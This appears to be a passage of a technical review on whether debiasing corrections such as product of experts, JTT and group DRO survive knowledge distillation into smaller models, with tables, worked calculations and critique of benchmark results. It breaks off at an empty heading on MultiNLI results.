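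Two accurate models will agree on most inputs because both are right, so measuring how closely a student matches its teacher requires a control. Stanton and colleagues compared each student with one distilled from a different teacher, and this second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first student did. They did not break agreement down by group, but Cheng and colleagues later found that students often diverge from their teachers most on examples where the shortcut fails.

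Later work has confirmed that students imitate their teachers imperfectly, but results differ on how much this matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never fully agreed with their teachers, and that on small datasets, students that agreed more also gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance.

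The most extensive follow-up, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), covers over 4,000 trained models and suggests that the teacher's training loss matters. It compares distilled students with independently trained networks and with students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability and so conveyed no information. Students of this uninformative teacher were often the most accurate, so higher accuracy after distillation doesn't show that the student learned anything specific to its teacher.

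In one experiment, a ResNet-50 teacher had a training loss of 0.0014. Predictions from students of the same size differed from the teacher's on 15.1% of test images, barely less than the 15.3% for independently trained networks. When stronger data augmentation raised the teacher's training loss to 0.67, the rates were 13.6% for students and 19.6% for independently trained networks, so distillation had transferred much more of the teacher's behavior.

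A teacher with almost no training loss outputs nearly the true label for every image it trained on, so distilling it on those images is close to ordinary training. If a debiased teacher and one that was not debiased have both memorised every training image, they will behave differently on a test set, but their soft labels on the training images will be nearly the same. A student trained on those images can therefore learn almost nothing about how the teachers differ. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test debiased teachers, so it is still unknown whether this happens with real debiasing methods.

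A higher temperature (τ) might help by magnifying small differences in the teacher's confidence, but the evidence conflicts. Stanton and colleagues got better agreement between student and teacher at τ = 4 than at τ = 1, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising τ reduced how much the student picked up from the teacher. The difference may come from their loss functions. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept the true labels in the loss and left out the τ² factor, so a higher temperature also weakened the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

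### Errors that grow in small groups

Accurate imitation can also do harm if the teacher is wrong about a group. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared distilled students with the same models trained only on true labels. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy. The "rare classes" rows use versions of the datasets in which the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest.

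| Task | Change in average accuracy | Change in the weakest or rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 to ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (ten worst classes) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes | +2.17 | −1.46 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst class) |
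| UCI Adult (income) | +3.10 | −5.94 (Asian men), −2.38 (Black women) |

To find out why, Lukasik and colleagues grouped the classes in the skewed CIFAR-100 into ten bands by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the bands, the teacher on average gave some wrong class more probability than the right one. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those bands, so it had picked up the teacher's errors and added more.

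Rarity alone doesn't predict the damage, since the worst class in the skewed CIFAR-10 improved. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on whether the teacher learned the class from the examples it had. Their teachers were not debiased, but the finding is still relevant to debiased teachers, which often remain least accurate on the smallest groups. The income result calls for some caution because it concerns small subgroups, whose scores can easily shift by chance.

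More recent papers also find that students inherit their teachers' biases. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) shows that a teacher trained on skewed classes gives too much probability to the common ones, and that its student does the same. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) argues from theory that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent errors however much data the student has.

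Mason-Williams and colleagues report that students copy errors more readily than correct answers. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. Part of the difference is probably a ceiling effect, because independent models already agree with the teacher on most of what it gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

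A developer with a biased student needs to know whether the student failed to imitate its teacher or the teacher itself was wrong. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a teacher that cannot represent part of the true task. As that missing part grows, the student's distance from the teacher doesn't change, but its error on the task rises. They propose the gap between the two as a diagnostic. For a debiased model, the developer would compare them within each small group. If the student matches its teacher on blond men but still misclassifies many of them, the teacher needs to be improved. If the student departs from an accurate teacher, the problem is in the distillation.

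### Properties that pass without examples

Distillation can also pass on some of a teacher's robustness. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on images with randomly altered colours, so that its predictions changed little when the colours did. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using images with normal colours. The teacher gave the same answer for the original and altered versions of an image 92.5% of the time, the distilled student 82.1%, and a student with no teacher 71.3%. Distillation therefore closed about half of the gap between the teacher and the student with no teacher, even though the distilled student never trained on an altered image. Students distilled from a teacher without the colour training scored considerably lower, so the benefit came from that training.

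They found something similar with handwritten digits. The teacher trained on plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits on patches of photographs, while the student trained only on the plain ones. The student still did better on the other two kinds than a network trained without a teacher. Results were weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, which suggests that similar architectures help.

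Insensitivity to colour resembles the insensitivity to backgrounds that a debiased bird classifier needs. But Ojha and colleagues did not add a shortcut to the transfer set, so their students could not reliably predict the teacher's answer from colour. A student distilled on Waterbirds can predict the teacher's answer from the background 95% of the time.

A student can inherit a teacher's bias even when the transfer set is balanced. Ojha and colleagues chose a set of face photographs on which a small network learned to classify gender about equally well across seven racial groups. They then used the same photographs to distill a teacher into that network. The teacher was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one racial group. Distillation improved the student's overall accuracy but helped less on that group, so the student became less fair.

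### Five candidate predictors

The mechanisms above suggest five testable hypotheses about the conditions under which a correction is more likely to survive distillation.

1. The correction shows in the teacher's outputs on the transfer set. Before distilling, a developer can compare the debiased teacher's soft labels with those of an ordinarily trained network of the same size, group by group. If they nearly coincide, distilling either network's outputs should give about the same student.

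2. The correction needs no input that the student lacks. A teacher that takes a person's recorded gender as an input may use it to even out its errors. If the student receives only a photograph, the correction should survive only as far as the photograph reveals the same information. Withholding the input from the teacher and measuring how much of its worst-group gain disappears would give a rough forecast of the student's loss.

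3. The teacher has not memorised its minority examples. Memorisation shows up as a wide gap between the teacher's accuracy on the minority examples it trained on and on new ones. When the gap is wide, distilling on new images should retain more of the correction than distilling on the teacher's training images. When it is narrow, the choice should matter less.

4. The student can compute the core feature. One test is to train a network of the student's size on group-balanced data, or on birds cut out from their backgrounds. If it does badly even then, retention should be low however good the teacher is. Doing well would not guarantee high retention, since Stanton and colleagues' students failed to match teachers that they had the capacity to match.

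5. The transfer set separates the core feature from the spurious one. The test is to keep the same teacher and student and vary the share of minority examples in a transfer set of fixed size. Retention should rise steeply at first and then level off, and it should rise most for students that can compute the core feature only roughly. If it stays flat even for those students, the least-squares picture is wrong about something important.

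## A benchmark of nine training methods

Testing these predictors would require applying the same distillation procedure to models trained with many debiasing methods. The closest experiment so far is the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues posted in October 2025. They distilled ordinary and debiased teachers into students of the same size or smaller, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

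The models are two families of language networks, BERT and T5, and two families of image networks, ResNet and ViT (the vision transformer). Each family comes in five sizes (tiny, small, medium, base and large), with BERT ranging from 2 layers to 24. Cheng and colleagues measure worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. The language tasks are MultiNLI and QQP, and in QQP a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Both have separate test sets designed so that a shortcut fails, HANS for MultiNLI and PAWS for QQP. The pairs in PAWS share most of their words whether or not they match in meaning.

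The benchmark's main summary measure is the spurious gap, the score on ordinary test data minus the score on the worst group or the hard test set. In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023), BERT-base with ordinary training has a gap of 22.1 points on MultiNLI and 57.5 on QQP.

Ordinary training was the only method run on both text and images. The text methods are three versions of product of experts, kernel whitening and curriculum debiasing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Curriculum Debiasing*, 2025) designed the last of these for language models fine-tuned by updating only a small share of their weights. The image methods are loss damping, per-sample gradient sampling and last-layer retraining. If product of experts and last-layer retraining behave differently here, the cause could be either the method or the kind of data.

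### Product of experts

Product of experts relies on a second model that knows only the shortcut. Training works as follows.

1. Build a bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, give it only the second sentence of each pair, called the hypothesis, so it has to guess from words such as "not". Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, give it the whole pair but use a very small network, which mostly learns shortcuts.
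2. For each training example, multiply the two models' probabilities class by class, then rescale them to sum to 1.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of this product against the true label, and use it to update the main model.
4. After training, throw the bias-only model away and use the main model alone.

In one of Sanh and colleagues' examples, the premise is that Jon stands in silence, and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The right answer is entailment, but their small network predicted contradiction, as it usually did when the hypothesis contained a negation.

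The invented numbers below show how the product changes training. There are three possible answers, and the main model currently gives the right one a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The last column is the size of the gradient on the main model's logit for the right answer, which is 1 minus the probability the product gives that answer.

| Bias-only model | Product's probability for the right answer | Gradient |
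|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on the right answer, 0.05 on each other | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| One third on each answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 on the right answer, 0.90 on one wrong answer | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Ordinary training would give a gradient of 0.60 in all three rows. With the product, examples where the shortcut fails have the most influence.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives a probabilistic justification. If the shortcut is independent of the rest of the example among examples with the same label, and the classes are equally common, then the correct probability of each label is proportional to its probability given the shortcut times its probability given the rest of the example. When the bias-only model supplies the first probability, the main model fits the data best by supplying the second.

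This matters for distillation because it changes the soft labels. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the shortcut favours the right one by 9 to 1 while the rest of the example favours it by 4 to 1. An ordinary model should combine these into odds of 36 to 1 and give the right answer a probability of 0.97, while a product-of-experts model should give it 0.80. If the shortcut instead favours the wrong answer by 9 to 1, the ordinary model's probability for the right answer falls to 0.31, while the product-of-experts model's stays at 0.80. So unless the teacher has memorised its training examples, its correction for the shortcut should change its outputs on the transfer set, even on typical examples.

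The choice of bias-only model complicates the benchmark. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the hypothesis-only model against shortcuts in the hypothesis. That model never sees the first sentence, so it can't detect overlap between the two sentences, which is what HANS tests. For HANS, they built a different bias-only model from syntactic and similarity features. Cheng and colleagues describe only the hypothesis-only version but test it on HANS, so their teacher may have had little correction for overlap to pass on to the student.

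The bias-only model also has to be weak. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41.4 million parameters to train a BERT-base of 110 million, the main model correctly classified 97% of the HANS pairs on which the shortcut fails, but only 28% of MultiNLI pairs, which is worse than guessing. Their usual bias-only model had 2 layers of width 128, the same dimensions as the benchmark's tiny BERT. A tiny BERT debiased this way may therefore learn to avoid much of what a network of its size can learn, with or without a teacher.

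### Kernel whitening, loss damping and gradient sampling

Kernel whitening acts on the model's features and needs no bias-only model. In biased data, shortcut features and useful features vary together, so a classifier tends to use both. Ordinary whitening removes the linear correlations between features. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) also target nonlinear relationships in *Kernel-Whitening*. They compute new features from the similarities between each sentence's representation and a set of reference representations, which makes many nonlinear relationships linear. They then weight the examples in each batch to minimize the covariance between the new features, and train the classifier with those weights.

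With BERT-base, this raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 70.9% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.4 points. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 43.2% for pairs with different meanings but fell from 96.9% to 72.7% for pairs with the same meaning.

Loss damping, from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, removes the reward for extreme confidence. Let m be the margin, the raw score in favour of the correct class. The usual loss for two classes, log(1 + exp(−m)), keeps falling as m grows. The damped loss replaces m with

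m · (1 − σ(m/T))

where σ is the logistic function and T is a constant. This quantity peaks at 0.278T, when m is about 1.28T, so a larger margin than that makes the loss worse. A model that uses the background gets larger margins on birds whose background matches than on the others. Pushing all margins towards one value discourages it from doing so. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.6%, averaged over two seeds.

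A teacher that fully equalised its margins would give every waterbird the same soft label. That label would give the student a finite target for every margin, so distillation alone could provide some of the same correction. The benchmark does not isolate this effect.

Per-sample gradient sampling trains a model more often on the examples that a biased model predicts poorly. In *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) first train a network with a loss that exaggerates its bias. They then compute the size of each example's loss gradient in the last layer and continue training on examples drawn with probability proportional to that size. Suppose the biased network gives the right class a probability of 0.95 for typical birds and 0.10 for birds on a mismatched background, and its features are about equally large for both. Each mismatched bird will then be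 drawn 18 times as often as a typical one. At that rate, mismatched birds that make up 5% of the data would fill almost half of each batch.

### Teachers and their students

Cheng and colleagues conclude that students are usually more biased than their teachers. On average, teachers scored 5.1 points higher than their students on ordinary test data and 7.3 points higher on the worst groups and hard test sets. These gaps are about as large as a typical gain from debiasing. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts, for example, raised BERT-base's overall accuracy on HANS by about 6 points, from 62.4% to 68.8%.

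But part of the 7.3 points probably comes from the teacher's size rather than any loss of the correction. Calculating retention would require the scores of the ordinarily trained small models. Cheng and colleagues trained those models but report differences between models, not their accuracies.

Students usually diverged from their teachers most on hard examples, but Cheng and colleagues report the reverse for tiny students. These findings conflict for a large teacher with a tiny student, because that pair belongs to both comparisons. Some students were right on hard examples that their teachers got wrong, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this could be a new debiasing ability. But any two imperfect models will differ in this way, so testing this suggestion requires a control like the one Stanton and colleagues used.

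Transfer looked best between models of similar size, where accuracy differences and disagreements were smallest. Their similar size partly explains this, since two such models would perform similarly even if neither had learned from the other.

Larger teachers did not reliably produce more robust students. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a tiny student under ordinary training, where the spurious gap rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points when the teacher grew from medium to base. They take this to mean that the student became more biased. But they discuss the numbers alongside a chart of differences between teacher and student. If 6.5 and 8.1 are such differences, the rise could also mean that the larger teacher was less biased. Either way, the example doesn't involve a debiased teacher.

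### Distilled and directly debiased students

The distilled student and the directly debiased one are the same size, so size can't explain a difference in their scores. On text, they scored within about a point of each other on the hard test sets, whatever the sizes of teacher and student. The distilled students did better on ordinary test data.

Cheng and colleagues describe the directly trained models as less biased because their spurious gap is smaller, which is misleading for text. Suppose a distilled model and a directly trained model both score 60% on the hard test set, but on ordinary data the distilled model scores 82% and the directly trained one 80%. The distilled model has the larger spurious gap, 22 points against 20, even though it does equally well on the hard set and better on ordinary data. A developer choosing between them should compare their scores on each test separately.

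Distillation is at a disadvantage on image datasets. The table shows how many percentage points higher the directly trained student's worst-group accuracy was than the distilled student's, averaged across these datasets. Negative numbers mean the distilled student did better.

| Teacher | Tiny student | Small student | Medium student | Base student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.5 | | | | |
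| Small | 1.6 | 0.6 | | | |
| Medium | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Base | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | |
| Large | 1.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Direct training won in 13 of the 15 pairings and scored 2.1 points higher on average across all 15. Its lead averaged 0.6 points when the teacher and student were the same size and 2.8 points when the teacher was larger. This is better evidence for matching teacher and student sizes than the comparison between teachers and students, because a difference in size between the models compared can't explain the lead.

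The first column also gives better evidence that a larger teacher can hurt. The directly trained tiny model is the same in every row, so any change down the column comes from the distilled student. The student's worst-group accuracy was 7 points lower with a base teacher than with a tiny one. With a large teacher, most of that gap disappeared, so the harm doesn't grow steadily with the teacher's size. The base teachers look unusually poor for every student, which may be due to something particular about those networks or their training. The averages also mix ordinary and debiased teachers, and have no standard deviations.

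### Differences between methods

The two product-of-experts methods that combine output probabilities changed in similar ways under distillation, while kernel whitening followed a different pattern. This may be because the students copied only the teacher's outputs, and kernel whitening acts on features. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two groups of methods differ in other ways. They found kernel whitening and the weak-learner version of product of experts especially sensitive to network size and random seed, possibly because kernel whitening recomputes its example weights from each small batch and the weak learner is as large as the smallest student.

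HANS scores vary a lot with the random seed. Sanh and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 6 points across six runs of ordinary BERT-base training, measured on the pairs where the shortcut fails. With three runs per setting, small differences between methods in the benchmark are very uncertain.

For several text methods, the teacher's lead over the student on the hard test sets stayed between 0 and 5 points across all sizes. This range is too wide for developers to predict a student's robustness in advance, although Cheng and colleagues suggest that a universal pattern may make that possible. If debiasing had added 6 points to the teacher's score, for example, the student could keep the entire gain or lose most of it.

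They also report that robustness to different biases transfers differently, because scores on two further test sets, SNLI and MRPC, varied more with student size than scores on HANS and PAWS did. But SNLI and MRPC are separate collections of the same kinds of sentence pairs, and neither isolates a second shortcut. The result supports only a weaker claim, that performance on new data can change separately from performance on the hard sets.

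### Layers and circuits

To find out why students diverge, Cheng and colleagues compared the internal activity of teachers and students using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. On ordinary test data, the student's early and later layers resembled the corresponding layers of the teacher. On the hard examples, the middle and later layers matched less well.

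This shows where the difference is but not what causes it. A student that gives different answers from its teacher will usually differ from it in the later layers as well. Showing that the mismatch causes the loss of robustness would require training students to match the teacher's later layers and checking whether their scores on hard examples improve.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much the attention heads, which move information between words, and the feed-forward blocks that follow them each raise or lower the output logit. Attention heads had a moderately positive effect in teachers but a negative one in distilled students, and they attribute this reversal to distillation. However, they also report negative effects in models trained without a teacher. If those are the small models that they compare with the distilled ones, size explains the reversal at least as well. Distilled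 students did rely more on the feed-forward blocks than directly trained ones. Size can't account for that difference, but no evidence yet connects it to worst-group accuracy.

### Three remedies

Cheng and colleagues then tried three changes to the procedure.

- Better data: they trained both teacher and student on less biased examples. For text, these were generated sentence pairs that earlier researchers had filtered to weaken shortcuts. For images, they used sets in which every group was equally common.
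- Stepwise distillation: they distilled the teacher into the next size down, used that student as the teacher for the next size, and so on.
- Teacher initialisation: the student started from the teacher's weights, or from its first few layers if the teacher was larger.

The first three columns of numbers are the published average differences between teacher and student, in points. The last column is the second of these minus the first.

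| Procedure | Ordinary test data | Worst group or hard test set | Spurious gap, as published | Spurious gap, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Teacher initialisation | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The published spurious gaps cannot be right if all the columns cover the same runs. When a student trails its teacher by 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 on hard examples, its spurious gap is 7.3 − 5.1 = 2.2 points larger than the teacher's. The same subtraction holds for averages over many runs. Cheng and colleagues may instead have averaged the absolute differences, but then the result could be at most 5.1 + 7.3 = 12.4. The published figure is 12.7, and the other three rows also exceed their limits, by more than rounding allows.

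The ranking of the remedies depends on which column is used. Better data helps most when judged by the published spurious gap. But when the difference in spurious gaps is calculated by subtraction, better data makes it larger, because it helps students catch up more on ordinary data than on hard examples. The most useful column for a developer is worst-group and hard-set accuracy, where the remedies recover 1.9, 1.4 and 0.8 of the 7.3 points. That order agrees with the published one, but the improvements are much smaller than a reader would expect from a fall from 12.7 to 8.2.

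Better data also changes the teacher, so the gap between teacher and student could shrink because the teacher got worse. For images, using better data also requires group annotations, which could be used to debias the small model directly. On hard examples, distilled students trailed directly trained ones by 0.7 points with plain distillation and by 0.2 with better data.

Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they converted a large teacher's layers to fit a smaller student for teacher initialisation. The layers need converting because their widths differ between sizes of BERT, T5 and ViT.

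### Limits of the design

The benchmark applies the debiasing method to the student while distilling from the teacher, so it tests whether a teacher helps when the student is already being debiased. It does not test plain distillation, where a team has only a finished teacher and a transfer set. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the debiasing and distillation objectives may interfere with each other. If they do, plain distillation could preserve more of the correction than the benchmark shows. It would preserve less if most of the correction in the benchmark came from debiasing the student directly.

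It is also unclear how strongly the teacher influences the student, because Cheng and colleagues list learning rates and numbers of epochs but not the temperature or the weight on the soft labels. They also put CelebA at 16,000 images and MultiNLI at 39,000 pairs, roughly a tenth of the usual sizes. These may be typing errors, but if the samples really were smaller, the results would apply to teachers trained on far fewer minority examples. Their earlier abstract for ICML 2025 lists training set size among the factors that determine the effect of distillation.

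The students matched only the teacher's outputs. Chormai and colleagues found that distillation methods differed greatly in robustness when the transfer set contained a shortcut, and concluded that students need to match the teacher's overall strategy as well as its predictions. Training the students to match the teacher's internal features might therefore change the results, especially for kernel whitening.

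A direct test could reuse most of the benchmark's models. It would distil each debiased teacher into a student trained without a debiasing objective. For every method and seed, it would then report the worst-group accuracy of that student, its teacher, the directly debiased student and the ordinary small model.

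## Teachers trained by reweighting or group-robust optimisation

Lee and Lee ran the plain distillation that the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues left out. They trained one ResNet-50 teacher with group DRO and another with Just Train Twice (JTT), then distilled each into a ResNet-18 on the original, unbalanced images. Both methods give small groups more weight during training, but only group DRO needs to know which images belong to those groups.

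### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) presents JTT, a method that upweights the examples an ordinary network gets wrong.

1. Train a first network in the ordinary way, but stop early. Liu and colleagues stopped after 60 epochs on Waterbirds and after one on CelebA.
2. Collect the training examples that this network gets wrong.
3. Repeat each of them many times in the training data (100 times on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA).
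4. Train a new network on the enlarged data and discard the first.

The early stop matters because a large network that trains for long enough classifies every training example correctly, which leaves no errors to collect.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these mistakes made up 19.1% of its errors, so it misclassified just under 260 images in total. Together with the published figures for the other groups, this total is enough to reconstruct roughly what the second network trained on.

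| Group | Images | Misclassified | Share of original data | Share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

By this reconstruction, the correlation between bird and background falls from 0.87 to about 0.1, but a student distilled on the original images still trains on data where it is 0.87.

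More than half of the misclassified images show waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network gets them wrong because waterbirds are rare overall. Leaving these images out of the upweighted set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every misclassified image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%. So on Waterbirds the correction comes mostly from the new group proportions and hardly depends on which images are chosen within each group.

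JTT needs no group labels for the training data, but it needs some for the validation data to choose the stopping point and the number of repeats. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small, since 119 images were enough on Waterbirds.

### Group DRO

Group DRO looks for the network weights θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

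min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss on group g. Training only on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g, with the weights summing to 1, and solve the equivalent problem

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ)

Each training step first updates the group weights and then the network. The new group weights are

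q_g ← q_g · exp(η L_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(η L_h)

where η is a step size, 0.01 by default. The network then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. The table shows this update for a batch with invented losses.

| Group | Loss | Weight before | Weight after one update | Weight after 100 updates at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.09 |
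| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.10 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.19 |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.62 |

For waterbirds on land, 0.25 × exp(0.01 × 2.0) is 0.2551, and dividing by the total of 1.0078 gives 0.253. One update barely changes the weight, but the changes compound. After 100 updates, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 400 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. In real training, the loss on the favoured group would fall and its weight would stop growing.

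With group labels, weights that respond to the losses work better than fixed ones. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with training that sampled every group equally often throughout. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% against 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% against 64.8%), where equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training. For JTT, which trains without group labels, updating the weights more often lowered accuracy. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set of errors every 10 epochs on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they did so every 50.

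Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong regularisation to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Under default settings, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO networks classified every training image correctly, but their worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, the latter no better than with ordinary training. Once every group's loss is close to zero, group DRO has no worst group to favour. A strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, raised the scores to between 84.6% and 88.3%.

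### What remains in the finished teacher

With either method, the finished teacher is an ordinary network, so its correction can reach the student only through the soft labels. Group DRO pushes the groups towards similar losses, and regularisation keeps those losses above zero, so the teacher's soft labels should show moderate confidence that is fairly even across groups. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly reports that Group DRO classified more minority examples correctly but lowered confidence. On an artificial dataset of squares, it also reduced accuracy somewhat on the majority groups.

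With JTT, more depends on how long the second network trains. If it memorises its training images, its soft labels for them will show little of the correction. If it stops earlier, the soft labels should reflect the altered data. Waterbirds make up 64% of the enlarged dataset, up from 23% in the original, so the teacher should favour "waterbird" when a bird is hard to make out. Lee and Lee do not report either teacher's soft labels by group, so their results don't show how strong this effect was.

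### The two methods as teachers

The table gives worst-group accuracies from Lee and Lee's experiments. The students trained on soft labels only, at τ = 4, and their scores are averages over three runs.

| | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, JTT | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8% | 86.0% | 90.7% | 77.2% |
| Distilled student | 84.9% | 73.6% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
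| Ordinary small model | 33.8% | 33.8% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| Directly debiased student | 81.1% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| Retention | 90% | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Distilled minus directly debiased | +3.8 points | −6.9 points | −2.0 points | −1.1 points |

The student kept more of the group DRO teacher's gain on Waterbirds but more of the JTT teacher's gain on CelebA, so these results don't support a general claim that one method's correction survives distillation better than the other's.

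JTT's 98% on CelebA is less impressive than it sounds because the teacher reached only 77.2%, slightly below what JTT achieved on the small network without a teacher. A student can easily come close to a teacher that is no better than a network of the student's own size. The second row is more useful for choosing a small model. The group DRO teacher produced the better student on both datasets, by 11.3 points on Waterbirds and 7.7 on CelebA.

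The CelebA figures also rest on very few images. If blond men are the worst group throughout, the JTT student's loss of 0.5 points is one photograph out of 180, and the group DRO student's loss of 6.3 points is 11. Sampling error on a score of 76.7% is about 6 points either way. Some of it cancels because teacher and student are tested on the same images, but it could still account for the 12-point difference in retention. The Waterbirds difference is less affected by sampling error. However, Lee and Lee report the spread across runs for every student but not for the teachers, so each method may be represented by a single teacher that happened to transfer well or badly.

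Retention also depends on how well the ordinary small model was tuned. Lee and Lee's main experiments add a few layers to the ResNet-18 to match the teacher's width. Without those layers, the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 18.6% instead of 33.8%. A better-tuned model might score much higher, since Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 60%. With 60% as the zero point, retention on Waterbirds would be 81% for group DRO and 52% for JTT. Group DRO would still rank above JTT, but JTT would look far worse.

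On CivilComments, Lee and Lee distilled only a group DRO teacher. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.9% for the teacher to 74.0% for the student. The ordinary small model scored 57.5%, so the student retained 77% of the teacher's advantage over it.

### Did the JTT teacher memorise its images?

Lee and Lee attribute the poor transfer from the JTT teacher on Waterbirds to overfitting. They found that training accuracy reached 100% in every group for both the teacher and a student distilled from it, which did not happen with the group DRO teacher. Their remark concerns students trained with their own method, which reuses the teacher's last layer, and not the plainly distilled students in the table, but both kinds of student were distilled from the same JTT teacher.

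The explanation is plausible because, as Lukasik and colleagues point out, matching a teacher on training images is only a proxy for matching it on new ones. The proxy is poor when a teacher correctly classifies all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but misclassifies about one in seven test images from its worst group.

The JTT student's score of 73.6% in the table counts against a strong version of this account. If the teacher's soft labels had been practically identical to the true labels, the student should have done about as well as the ordinary small model, which scored 33.8%. The soft labels therefore probably still carried much of the correction. A network can classify every training image correctly but with low confidence on some of them, especially under a strong weight penalty. This would show up in each group's average training loss but not in training accuracy.

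Two experiments could resolve this question. The first would use group DRO alone, because Sagawa and colleagues' settings already produce Waterbirds networks that memorise to very different degrees.

| Group DRO setting | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 74.2% | 86.0% |

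If memorisation harms transfer, the early-stopped teacher should have the highest retention and the default teacher the lowest. If all three teachers have similar retention, something else about JTT is harming transfer.

The second experiment would split the training images into two halves with the same group proportions and train a JTT teacher on one half. One student would then learn from the teacher's soft labels on that half, and another from those on the other half. The two transfer sets would differ only in whether the teacher had trained on them, so a better result for the second student would suggest memorisation by the teacher. CelebA would suit this experiment better than Waterbirds, where each half would have only 28 waterbirds on land.

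### Distilling or debiasing the small model directly

In three of the table's four comparisons, applying the debiasing method directly to the small network worked better than distilling a teacher trained with that method. The exception was group DRO on Waterbirds, where the distilled student scored 3.8 points higher. On CivilComments, the small network scored 77.3% when trained directly with group DRO and 74.0% when distilled. The CelebA and CivilComments margins are small enough to be partly due to chance, but neither is a reason to expect a larger teacher to make up for what distillation loses.

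The comparisons for group DRO assume that the developer has group labels for the training data. A developer without them can run JTT on the small network, or distil a group DRO teacher that somebody else trained with labels. Distilling was better on all three datasets:

| | JTT on the small network | Distilled from a group DRO teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| CelebA | 77.8% | 84.4% |
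| CivilComments | 60.0% | 74.0% |

This is the strongest practical case in these experiments for distilling a debiased teacher. The developer needs group labels only once, to train the teacher, and the student gets much of the benefit without them. A JTT teacher lacks this advantage, because anyone who can distil it on labelled images could usually run JTT on the small network instead, given the same small validation set.

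### The MultiNLI result

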